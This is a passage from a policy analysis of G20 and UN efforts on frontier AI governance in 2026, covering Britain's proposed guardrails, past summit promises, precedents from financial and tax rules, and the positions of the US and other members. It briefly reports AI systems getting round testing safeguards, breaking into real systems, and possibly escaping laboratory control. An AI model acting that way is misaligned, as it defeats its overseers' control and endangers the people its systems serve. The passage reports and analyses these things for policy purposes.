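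The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that universal membership gives the dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard for governments to get beyond what the least willing will accept. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to go further, towards "common understandings". It is the last session that the General Assembly has authorised so far.

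That session will fall in the middle of the British presidency. Britain could use it to gauge how countries outside the G20 respond to the guardrails, more than six months before the Manchester summit. But governments that share China's view of the UN may ask why the G20's 21 members should settle the matter outside the UN.

### Which promises lasted

| Who promised | What outsiders could check | What happened |
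|---|---|---|
| Governments at Bletchley | A second meeting in 2024; support for shared research | They met in May 2024, and the scientific report was still appearing in 2026 |
| Four developers at Bletchley | Government testing before release | Three had not given access by April 2024; access later grew but still depends on consent |
| Governments at Seoul | Proposals for shared risk thresholds by early 2025 | No shared thresholds |
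| Companies that signed the Seoul commitments | A published safety framework by February 2025 | By December 2025, 12 of 20 had published one, two had partly complied and six had published nothing |
| Governments at Paris and New Delhi | Almost nothing | Nobody could show a breach |

Governments have reliably kept promises to meet or to fund research. But they failed to agree on the point at which AI becomes dangerous, even though most of the governments involved were allies. Companies did fairly well at publishing documents, but less well at giving outsiders access.

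If the Manchester Compact follows the same pattern, openness about risks and incidents should be the easiest guardrail to get companies to follow, provided it has a deadline and a list of the companies expected to comply. Independent checks would be harder. A common test for human control would be harder still, because it resembles the thresholds ministers promised at Seoul and never produced.

### Did including China cost precision?

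China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but not at Seoul, where governments made their most precise promise. This is what one would expect if governments had to accept vaguer wording to get China's consent. Beijing has an obvious reason to resist a detailed text, since shared thresholds would commit it to judging its own developers by tests that foreign governments helped write.

China's presence probably made the summit texts less precise, but four summits are too few to separate its effect from that of other differences between them. Only 11 parties signed the leaders' text at Seoul, compared with about 60 in Paris and more than 90 in New Delhi, and a text usually gets weaker as the number of signatories grows. The hosts also wanted different things, and by 2026 the American government had as much reason as the Chinese to insist on the word "voluntary".

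Leaving China out at Seoul also had drawbacks. The more precise promise made there was not kept anyway, and Beijing had made no commitment that might have led it to press 01.AI, Minimax or Zhipu for their missing frameworks. At Bletchley, China signed a plainer warning about catastrophic harm than governments agreed in New Delhi. A G20 declaration needs China's consent, so Britain could repeat the Seoul format only by settling for a pledge among willing governments.

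## Has the G20 ever turned principles into standards that countries follow?

The G20 has at least twice got countries to change their rules without a treaty, first on banking after the 2008 crash and later on taxing multinational companies. In both cases another organisation did the detailed work. A diplomat quoted by allAfrica called the G20 a "ginger group", meaning it prods other bodies into acting. Its members have made promises on AI since 2018, but these have produced no comparable rules.

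### The AI declarations

G20 leaders first took up AI at Buenos Aires in 2018, when they pledged to continue work on it. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, trade and digital ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles, which leaders welcomed at their Osaka summit later that month. The Principles are non-binding, and ministers drew them from a recommendation that the OECD had adopted in May, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The main change was that China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not the OECD, also accepted them.

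The first part of the Principles applies to the people who build and use AI, and covers inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The second part recommends policies to governments, such as funding research and training workers. The United States and China therefore both accepted precursors to Burnham's guardrails on human control and openness in 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency.

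Later summits added little. At Riyadh in 2020 leaders promised to promote discussion of AI, and at Rome in 2021 to advance the Principles while considering the needs of small firms. Global Policy found nothing groundbreaking in the Riyadh, Rome or Bali texts. At New Delhi in 2023 leaders favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and promised further discussions "on international governance for AI".

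In the Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, the G20 (2025) reaffirmed the Principles and listed matters that "must be addressed", including safety, transparency and "appropriate human oversight". The list is almost the same as New Delhi's and doesn't specify who should address these matters or how. Leaders again promised further discussions but dropped the words "on international governance for AI", though they recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation. They also welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa Initiative and encouraged wider access to computing power, training and data on the continent.

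The United States, which boycotted the summit, told other governments through diplomatic channels not to sign a communiqué, according to IPS's *South Africa's G20 Presidency* (2025). But its absence did not make the declaration more demanding. The G20 Research Group judged most of the 195 commitments weak because they largely promised to continue existing work. American opposition, it seems, was not the only thing keeping the other members from agreeing on strict AI rules.

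Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more positive. He analysed 71 official documents and argues that the G20 has built up cooperative governance over nine years. He is right that members now share a vocabulary, so Britain won't have to persuade them that human oversight matters. But no government has had to accept an inspection or a deadline as a result.

### How well do members keep their promises?

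The G20 Research Group has tracked members' compliance since the first leaders' summit in 2008. After each summit it selects some of the commitments, gathers public evidence of what members have done, and scores each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. It converts the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). A member that started work on every commitment and finished none would score 50%.

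The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the Rio summit's 174 commitments. Members' compliance averaged +0.40, or 70%.

| Member | Compliance after Rio |
|---|---|
| Brazil, European Union | 92% |
| Japan, United Kingdom | 88% |
| Australia, Canada, Italy, South Korea | 81% |
| China, France, Germany | 77% |
| Indonesia | 73% |
| India, South Africa | 69% |
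| Türkiye | 65% |
| Mexico | 62% |
| African Union | 58% |
| Saudi Arabia | 50% |
| Argentina, Russia | 42% |
| United States | 27% |

Small differences in the table mean little because, with 13 commitments, raising one judgement from partial to full adds almost four percentage points, which is the whole gap between China and Canada. The United States scored too low for this to explain its result. Trump was president for most of the period, and his government had opposed much of what Biden signed at Rio, including the commitments on climate and gender.

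*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that G20 members' compliance with their commitments averaged 71% across 447 assessments from 2008 to 2024. Compliance was 76% for financial regulation, 75% for both taxation and digital policy, and 60% for crime and corruption.

The AI scores show why that comparison is misleading. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members it assessed, including Russia and China, 100% for the New Delhi promise on AI. Members had promised to promote cooperation and further discussions, so they could comply by cooperating and discussing. The evidence for Argentina's full score included a seminar on web accessibility and AI.

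The Rome promise was harder to keep, because members had undertaken to put the AI Principles into practice. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required members to take concrete steps in five areas, backed by money, legislation or new institutions, and to give some attention to small firms. Ten members complied fully, nine partially and South Africa not at all, and the average score was 73%. But the five areas came from the part of the Principles addressed to governments. A country could comply fully through research grants, digital infrastructure, supportive policy, training and international cooperation, without requiring any developer to test a model.

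These studies also can't show that a government acted because of the G20. Most large economies, for example, would have funded AI research anyway. The scores are useful for comparing how well members kept the same promise, but a high score on an easy promise isn't evidence that members would keep a hard one.

### Bank rules after the 2008 crash

Gordon Brown chaired the G20's London summit on 2 April 2009, during the global financial crisis. Leaders had agreed 47 actions in Washington the previous November, and in London they published a progress report on each one. They also turned the Financial Stability Forum, an existing group of financial authorities, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a broader mandate and a larger secretariat in Basel. According to the FSB, membership opened to others, including the G20 countries that had not been in the Forum.

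The FSB cannot make binding decisions. But in the G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009), leaders agreed that FSB members would apply international financial standards and undergo periodic peer reviews, in which other members check whether a country has applied the standards.

The rules on bank capital, the money of its own that a bank can lose before its creditors suffer, show how the system works:

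1. G20 leaders set a task and a date. In London they asked the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, to recommend new minimum levels of capital in 2010.
2. The committee wrote the standards, known as Basel III. It published the first parts in 2010 and the last in 2017.
3. Each government or regulator put them into domestic rules.
4. The committee checked whether each country had met the deadline and, separately, whether its rules matched the standard and how much any difference mattered.
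5. The committee published the results country by country, and the FSB reported on progress to the G20.

The last two steps put pressure on officials who must keep meeting the colleagues they have let down. A government that has imposed an expensive rule on its own banks also has a reason to complain about one that hasn't, since the other country's banks may gain an advantage. Large members also face criticism. *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general, lists China and the EU among the jurisdictions with a failing grade on emergency funding for failing banks. A peer review published in October 2026 covered the same topic.

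G20 members have carried out their early financial reforms more fully than the later ones. According to the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), they have adopted most of the 2010 bank standards, though often well after the deadline, and have largely completed the reforms to derivatives trading. The 2017 bank standards were due in January 2023, but in October 2025 the review still listed notable gaps in eight G20 countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU had also delayed its rules on trading risk.

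Britain planned to apply its remaining Basel III rules from 2027. American regulators had proposed theirs in 2023, failed to win public acceptance and set no new date. G20 communiqués repeatedly reminded members of Basel III, mentioning it 27 times between 2009 and 2024. Peer review can evidently embarrass a partly willing government into acting, but it has not overcome determined opposition at home.

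The FSB found that members were best at implementing the reforms they agreed soon after the crash. It suggests that the memory of the crisis motivated them, and that the pandemic later distracted regulators. Even the successful reforms were slow. The first Basel III standards took until 2010, and the FSB expects full implementation to come almost 20 years after the work began. It also credits the reforms with helping to prevent a worse banking crisis in 2023, although it is not a neutral judge of its own programme.

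The London summit also used a quicker method against tax havens. On the day of the summit, the OECD published a list of countries assessed against a standard for sharing tax information. G20 leaders threatened those that fell short with countermeasures, such as extra taxes on payments sent there. Several jurisdictions had already made new commitments before the leaders issued their declaration. The threat probably helped, since a haven that refused to cooperate could lose the business it attracted as a tax haven.

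### The global minimum tax

A multinational company can cut its tax bill by reporting profits in a low-tax country where it does little real business, a practice called base erosion and profit shifting. The G20 and the OECD began a joint project against it and opened the project to countries outside both groups. In 2021 most of the participants agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country.

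The agreement works even if some countries refuse to raise their rates. Suppose a German group's subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the group has paid €10 million less than the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect that €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, Germany can collect the money from the parent company. If the parent were in a country with no rule for doing this, other countries where the group operates could collect it.

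The low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, because another government collects the tax it forgoes. This gives it a much stronger incentive to join than a bad peer review would. Willing countries can also put pressure on the rest this way, provided enough companies do business in the willing countries.

Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. That June, the G7 agreed to exclude American-owned groups from the rules that let a parent's country or third countries collect the missing tax. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the justification was that American law already taxed these groups' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. In November, the G20 leaders at Johannesburg said only that they sought a solution "acceptable for all".

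On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that all 147 members of the wider group had accepted the exemption, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January. Other countries can qualify in principle, but only the United States met the criteria at the time, according to RSM, an accounting firm. American multinationals must still pay domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026).

In the example, an American group with the same subsidiary would now owe the €10 million only if the low-tax country charged its own top-up tax. If it didn't, the German competitor would still pay in full, while the American group would pay nothing under these rules, though it might still owe American tax. The exemption also gives the low-tax country less reason to charge a top-up, because not charging one might attract American investment.

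Critics cited by RegFollower argue that the exemption costs governments billions in revenue and shifts the momentum for tax reform towards the UN. Defenders of the exemption can reply that the minimum tax survived and kept its 147 participants. But participants don't necessarily apply the tax, which takes effect only where countries pass their own laws. To accommodate the United States, which left the agreement, countries that have passed those laws must now also write the American exemption into their rules or guidance, as RSM US explains.

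### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The bank reforms moved quickly at first because they followed a fresh crisis. According to the G20's own review of its work from 2008 to 2024, which Kirton summarises, crisis was the key cause of its effectiveness. In 2009 nearly every leader came to London with an economy in trouble. AI has had alarming incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, but most G20 governments have yet to suffer a serious loss from a model that escaped human control. The minimum tax suggests that a sudden crash isn't essential, though governments shared an interest in the missing revenue. If AISI is right that clear evidence may come too late, waiting for a crisis would defeat the purpose of safety standards.

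AI only partly meets the condition that a technical body already exists. The Basel Committee and the OECD had decades of experience before G20 leaders gave them these tasks. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the two-year-old network of testing bodies to which AISI belongs, but China, India and Brazil are not members. At the 2009 London summit, leaders widened the Financial Stability Forum's membership and gave it a bigger job, and Britain could propose the same for the network. Its members would then have to decide how much to tell Chinese and American officials about each other's most dangerous models, which is a more sensitive matter than comparing bank capital.

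The network would also need something to measure. Bank supervisors can check a capital ratio and tax officials can check whether a company paid 15% tax, but nobody has an equivalent number for human control of AI. Incident reporting would suit peer review better, because reviewers could check whether each country had passed a law, named an authority and set a deadline.

Another option is a new body, such as the G20 coordinating committee on AI that the Global Solutions Initiative has proposed, which an informal forum would precede. This would require a more institutional G20 than members have so far wanted. The FSB already works on AI in finance, as Bailey (2026) told ministers in October in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. It could help with AI failures at banks, but it has no authority over the companies that train the models.

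The United States supported stronger financial regulation in 2009, when its Treasury listed it among the London summit's achievements. American support for AI standards is much less certain, because Trump has rejected global control of AI. The global minimum tax agreement shows that a deal can survive American withdrawal if the other countries grant an exemption. But exempting American developers from AI standards would be far more damaging, because the standards would then miss many of the most capable models, whereas the minimum tax still covers thousands of companies without American groups.

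The British plan does least to meet the last condition, a consequence for staying out. As of 6 December 2026, Britain had proposed no penalty for a country that declined the Compact. Members could take the same approach as the minimum tax and refuse to let a developer sell a frontier model in their markets until an independent body had checked it. If the developer's own government would not arrange the check, another member's testing body could do it. The EU's AI Act already works a little like this, because it applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market.

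Such a rule would not reach a model that a company used only internally, and it would be hard to enforce against open-weight models. Washington might also demand an exemption, as it did on tax. Many governments want AI companies to build data centres and offer their best models locally, so they may expect to lose more by joining than by staying out. Under the minimum tax, by contrast, a low-tax country that stayed out lost revenue to its neighbours.

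## How has the United States responded?

By 6 December 2026, the press had reported no American reply to the Manchester Compact. Other governments have to infer the US position from a speech President Trump gave a few hours before Burnham's, how American officials ran the G20 in 2026, and the administration's actions on AI at home and with China. Trump's speech was a flat refusal, but his administration's conduct is harder to interpret, because it has forced a developer to withdraw frontier models and has agreed to talk to Beijing about AI incidents.

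### Trump's speech to the General Assembly

About half an hour into a 37-minute speech on 22 September, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) gives the full sentence, from a report in The Hill. He also announced that the US government would now call the technology "super intelligence", saying "artificial" undersold it. He hoped the rest of the world would follow, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026), an AFP report.

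Researchers normally use "superintelligence", Trump's new term, for AI far beyond human ability. If G20 negotiators adopted the term, a developer could later argue that the agreement did not cover its current models.

In The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), Reuters reports that Trump repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax. He said that America was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to those about climate change. But he said American law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if needed.

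The speech put Trump at odds with some of the companies whose growth he was defending. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported the next day that Amodei and Altman were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight he had just rejected. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position she contrasted even with Xi Jinping's. Even an isolated government can block a G20 text.

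### The case for the American position

There is a serious argument for what Trump said, and it does not depend on the warnings being a hoax.

The American response starts with rivalry with China. In a letter to Lutnick and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, C4IP (2026), an American lobby group for intellectual property rights, wrote that competition over AI and other technologies was "becoming more consequential by the day". It cited a new Chinese five-year plan to strengthen thousands of small technology companies. The letter is mostly about patents, but its reasoning extends to safety rules. An American developer that hid an incident would risk leaks, lawsuits and hearings in Congress, while outsiders would find it much harder to catch a Chinese developer doing the same. A common rule could therefore slow down American developers while Chinese developers ignored it.

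Safety measures could delay American companies substantially. Amodei recommends waiting up to 90 days before using each new model in a company's research. If American companies waited the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not, the Americans would lose about nine months over three generations of models. The four guardrails include no such wait, but outside checks also take time.

Trump's distrust of international bodies is partly about accountability. In the same speech he told the UN to stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". Americans can vote out a president who regulates AI badly, but not an inspector at an international agency. If the agency recruited from every G20 member, Chinese and Russian officials might also get a close look at American models. The complaint about bureaucrats fits the G20 less well than the UN, since the G20 has no staff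 of its own. The two leaders were also closer on accountability than they sounded, since Burnham reserved the fundamental decisions for "elected governments" that same evening.

The last part of the case is that national oversight is stronger. Many leading AI developers are based in the United States, where the authorities can demand documents and prosecute executives. A leaders' declaration gives nobody those powers. Any G20 standard would also take effect only through national law, so the US government can reasonably ask what an international standard adds.

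For other countries it adds quite a lot. A model that escapes from a laboratory in California could attack a hospital in Leeds, whose patients have no vote in American elections and no right to a warning. Law enforcement also tends to act after the damage is done, whereas incident reports and checks before release are meant to come before it. The argument about China rests on the assumption that the main danger is losing the race. If neither country can control its most capable systems, winning is not much use, and each government would want to know what was happening in the other's laboratories. The United States could hardly ask China for that information without offering something similar.

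### How Washington ran the G20

On 1 September, three weeks before the speech, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Ministers were gathering in Chapel Hill at the time. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington wanted to keep members from creating institutions that could write rules at all, rather than to propose rules it preferred. American officials had taken much the same position at the Paris summit.

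The speakers suited the message. Altman and Huang came in person and Elon Musk appeared by video, a line-up Stan thought unusual for a meeting of governments. The Watcher Post's *G20 a trazione americana* (2026), an Italian analysis, describes the same aim across that week's meetings in North Carolina: fewer multilateral structures, and more growth, investment and technological leadership. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told finance ministers that growth was the way out of record global debt.

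The Americans got most of what they wanted from Chapel Hill. Ministers warned in their statement against excessively strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, a Thai report that draws on the Japanese news agency Kyodo. C4IP was pleased that the ministers also recognised the drawbacks of delaying or forgoing innovation. Kratsios praised "flexible policy frameworks". The host department's published summary of the results mentions no new institution.

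One item in that summary helps Britain. U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six groups of shared principles, one of which is titled "AI for standards and standards for AI". So the United States chaired a meeting at which every government present, including its own, accepted AI standards as a proper subject for the G20. The value of this to Britain depends on what kind of standard the Americans meant. Engineers and companies write many technical standards, such as common definitions or test methods, for their own convenience. A standard way of measuring how often a model ignores its instructions would be useful to an inspector, but it would not oblige anyone to allow an inspection.

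The request to create no new bodies also did not apply to existing ones. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan considers this awkward for Washington because the warning came from a multilateral body. But the FSB dates from 2009, and American officials can value its work and still refuse to set up an equivalent for AI. If Britain proposed expanding the network of AI testing bodies, to which the United States already belongs, British officials could truthfully say they were not creating a new body. American negotiators might reply that giving the network new members and a new role would effectively make it one.

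It is also unclear how firmly the whole administration holds this position. During the Chapel Hill meeting, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy but was struggling with divisions at home. A British sherpa may therefore get different answers from different American officials, at least until Trump settles the matter.

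### The Miami declaration

The United States has also tried to narrow the G20 leaders' agenda. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing two delegates, that American negotiators pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender when the sherpas met in Washington at the end of June to work on the Miami declaration. The delegates said the Americans wanted to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One complained that the host was treating the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi".

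Both delegates spoke anonymously, and the White House and the State Department did not immediately respond, so this is one side's account of a private negotiation. But the account fits the public record, since Rubio had already cut the working groups to four.

AI was not among the subjects the delegates listed, but it has a place at the summit. 第一财经's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from a Chinese business news outlet, describes the Chapel Hill statement as preparation for the leaders' meeting. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of articles by leaders and analysts, lists technology as the third of three summit themes, after growth and energy, and describes it as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". Any passage on AI in the declaration will probably resemble the Chapel Hill statement and say far more about investment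 than about losing control of AI.

As of early December, members had not agreed the declaration. Базанов and Костина (2026), in *Заключить контакт*, reported on 4 December that the United States wanted to rewrite the rules of world trade in a way that would legitimise Trump's tariffs, and that other members opposed this. A diplomat told them that Russia was looking for a compromise. Their newspaper, Izvestia, receives Russian government funding and has an interest in presenting Moscow as the peacemaker, but a quarrel over tariffs is plausible after the dispute in Asheville over trade imbalances. On the same day, the German researcher Lars Brozus published an assessment of the American G20 presidency with "disruptive" in its title (*Finale in Miami*, 2026).

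A dispute about tariffs could affect the Manchester Compact as much as one about AI. If members cannot settle it, the United States may fall back on a chair's statement, and Britain would begin its year with no agreed leaders' text to build on. An agreed declaration could be worse for Britain if it included the American request for no new oversight bodies. That wording would not be binding, but any government that disliked a British proposal in 2027 could point out that Britain had accepted the opposite a few months before. Stan makes a similar point about the Chapel Hill talks, arguing that a sentence governments have agreed on is harder to undo than a speech.

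### Early access to models at home

Trump's promise not to stifle AI seems inconsistent with his administration's actions three months earlier. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are usually meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), as its title suggests, treats the result as licensing in practice.

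This shows that the administration does not oppose all government control of AI. It seems to want control that it can use case by case, on its own judgement, which is nearly the opposite of a common standard. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still refusing in early November to disclose details of the arrangement. Unless Washington shows them the framework privately, British officials would find it hard to write a standard compatible with it.

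The framework serves something like Burnham's September aim of "preparedness", but mainly for Americans. Foreign hospitals and banks would depend on Washington to pass on any warning. The 30 days count back from release, so the framework does not cover a model while a company uses it only internally.

The government's voluntary testing agreements with developers and the independent audits in the White House commitment resemble Burnham's guardrail on independent checks. They suggest that the administration does not object to testing when it sets the terms and American institutions run the tests.

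### The defence partnership with Britain

Burnham first met Trump on the day they both spoke at the UN. Beforehand, he told reporters that he would look for "common ground" and that the two had "found a connection" in two phone calls, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026). Trump had called him "a nice guy" but "unfortunately" a liberal.

The most visible common ground was the AI defence partnership. Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain was "developing" it with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. He gave no further detail in the speech (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*), but the word "developing" suggests that the two governments had not yet finished it.

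The partnership suits American preferences because it involves two friendly governments and outside attackers and, as described, puts no duty on OpenAI or Anthropic. Helping a British water company survive an AI-assisted attack is a different task from making a developer report that its model has escaped, but the two could connect. Officials who defend infrastructure together need to tell each other which models are dangerous and why, and an incident-reporting standard would collect that kind of information. However, a prime minister who wants to keep American help against cyberattacks may be slower to press Washington over the Compact.

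### What Trump and Xi agreed

More surprisingly, the United States has also shown flexibility by talking to China. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel is close to what Burnham wants under his second guardrail, except that only two governments would use it. By announcing it, the US also conceded, as the speech did not, that something could go wrong with AI in one country that the other would need to hear about quickly.

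The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the accounts differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

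These accounts are compatible but describe different commitments. A rule about military decisions would apply to armed forces and place no duty on companies that train models. "Always under human control" is so vague that it could cover every AI system or none. Without a joint text, either government can later say it agreed only to its own version.

Even so, Burnham can use Shenzhen. The Chinese government says it discussed human control, his first guardrail, with Trump, and Trump himself used the word "guardrails". A British negotiator could present the Compact as a written version of what the two presidents have already said. Trump would then find it harder to call it a globalist scheme.

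The risk for Britain is that the United States and China decide they do not need anyone else. Two governments can keep secrets more easily than the G20's 21 members, and they can trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. American officials may see a G20 agreement as a weaker version of what they already have if the bilateral talks work, or conclude that China cannot be trusted with a wider agreement if they fail.

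### Standards, or someone to enforce them?

As of 6 December, no American official appears to have publicly accepted or rejected the four guardrails. Enikos's summary of Politico's analysis lists American "reservations" first among the obstacles Britain has to overcome, but does not say they are a response to the Compact. The United States has ordinary reasons for not having responded yet. It still holds the presidency, its negotiators are trying to finish their own declaration, and Britain has asked for agreement to four aims without yet offering a text. The handover in Miami will be the obvious occasion for an answer.

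The US answer will depend on what Washington objects to. If it objects to an international body with power over American companies, Britain can avoid the problem, because the Compact as announced does not include one. If it objects to common standards themselves, careful drafting will not help, because the Compact is supposed to contain them.

Several facts support the milder reading. Trump rejected a scheme "to control" AI, and the official who spoke on 1 September objected to new oversight bodies. At Chapel Hill, the United States put AI standards on the agenda. Ministers there affirmed national sovereignty, which is compatible with common rules that each country applies itself. The administration has also accepted early access, outside audits and an incident channel in arrangements it controls.

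Other evidence suggests that the administration objects to more than international enforcement. A president who thinks the warnings are a hoax has little reason to accept any duty based on them, whoever enforces it. The ministers' warning at Chapel Hill was about strict rules in general, which could include national ones. At home, the administration has relied on voluntary promises and unpublished requests, which it can change at will. A published standard would limit that freedom even without foreign inspections. On balance, the administration seems firmly opposed to an international enforcer but willing to negotiate on standards, though perhaps only those that require little more than American companies already do.

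British officials could test this early by circulating a single draft rule at their first sherpa meeting, under which each member would require its developers to report a model's escape to a national authority within 72 hours. The rule would create no new body and give foreign inspectors no right of entry. To comply, the United States would probably need a law from Congress, or at least a new federal rule. If American negotiators argued about the number of hours or which agency should receive the reports, Britain would know that common standards were possible. If they replaced "require" with "encourage", Britain would know that their main objection had not been to an enforcer.

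## How have the other G20 members responded?

None of the 19 G20 members other than Britain and the United States was known to have accepted or refused the British plan by 6 December 2026, less than a week after the announcement of the Manchester Compact on 30 November. Some may have replied privately or in their national press, and silence this early does not amount to a refusal.

Several members set out their own positions in texts they signed or proposed before the Compact was named. These texts suggest what a government might want in return for its consent, but not whether it will consent. The most developed alternative comes from Norway and Finland, which have no national seats in the G20.

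### The Norwegian-Finnish initiative

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close touch with other leaders about AI by mid-September. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports his remark alongside a public warning the week before from Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic.

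On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) fits on a single page. Its signatories note that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and then make three requests:

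1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that every region has scientific expertise and evaluation it can trust.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

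The call for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds, because it is addressed to companies and the signatories do not say who would make the testing mandatory. A company could comply by adding a test to its own rules, which it could later change. The proposed institution is the most ambitious part, but the signatories ask UN members only to explore it.

The launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the countries are G20 members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which brings the total to six of the G20's 21 members. The other 15 countries are Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

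*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish announcement, also gives the figure of 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, either because another country had joined or because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. She listed the big AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The appeal remained open to new signatures.

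The signatories may not have given up much by signing. Less than three weeks before the launch, Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU had endorsed the Chapel Hill principles, which IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes as aimed at accelerating innovation and investment. A government can want both faster innovation and tested models, but the Chapel Hill ministers also warned against strict rules, which is hard to reconcile with compulsory testing before release.

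### How it differs from the British plan

Both plans call for human control, incident reporting, independent evaluation and common standards. The Norwegian-Finnish text is more explicit than the four guardrails about the access that evaluators need. The guardrails no longer include the word "access".

The clearest difference is that Burnham has not proposed a new institution. That should make his plan more acceptable to officials in Washington, who, Stan reported, intended to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. But without a common institution, each government would mostly be checking its own developers, and other governments would have to trust the results.

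Leaders join the Norwegian-Finnish initiative by signing it, so nobody can veto the text and reluctant governments can decline to sign. But if the Compact becomes part of a G20 leaders' declaration, every member must accept the wording.

The United States has not signed the Norwegian-Finnish text. If an American developer found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, signatories could not cite an American promise that the developer would test the model or report what it found. A G20 declaration with American consent would contain such a promise, though probably a vaguer one. Britain's method accepts that loss of precision for a chance of including the countries where frontier developers work.

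Testing before "deployment" would also miss models that a company uses only internally, a gap that the British plan has yet to close.

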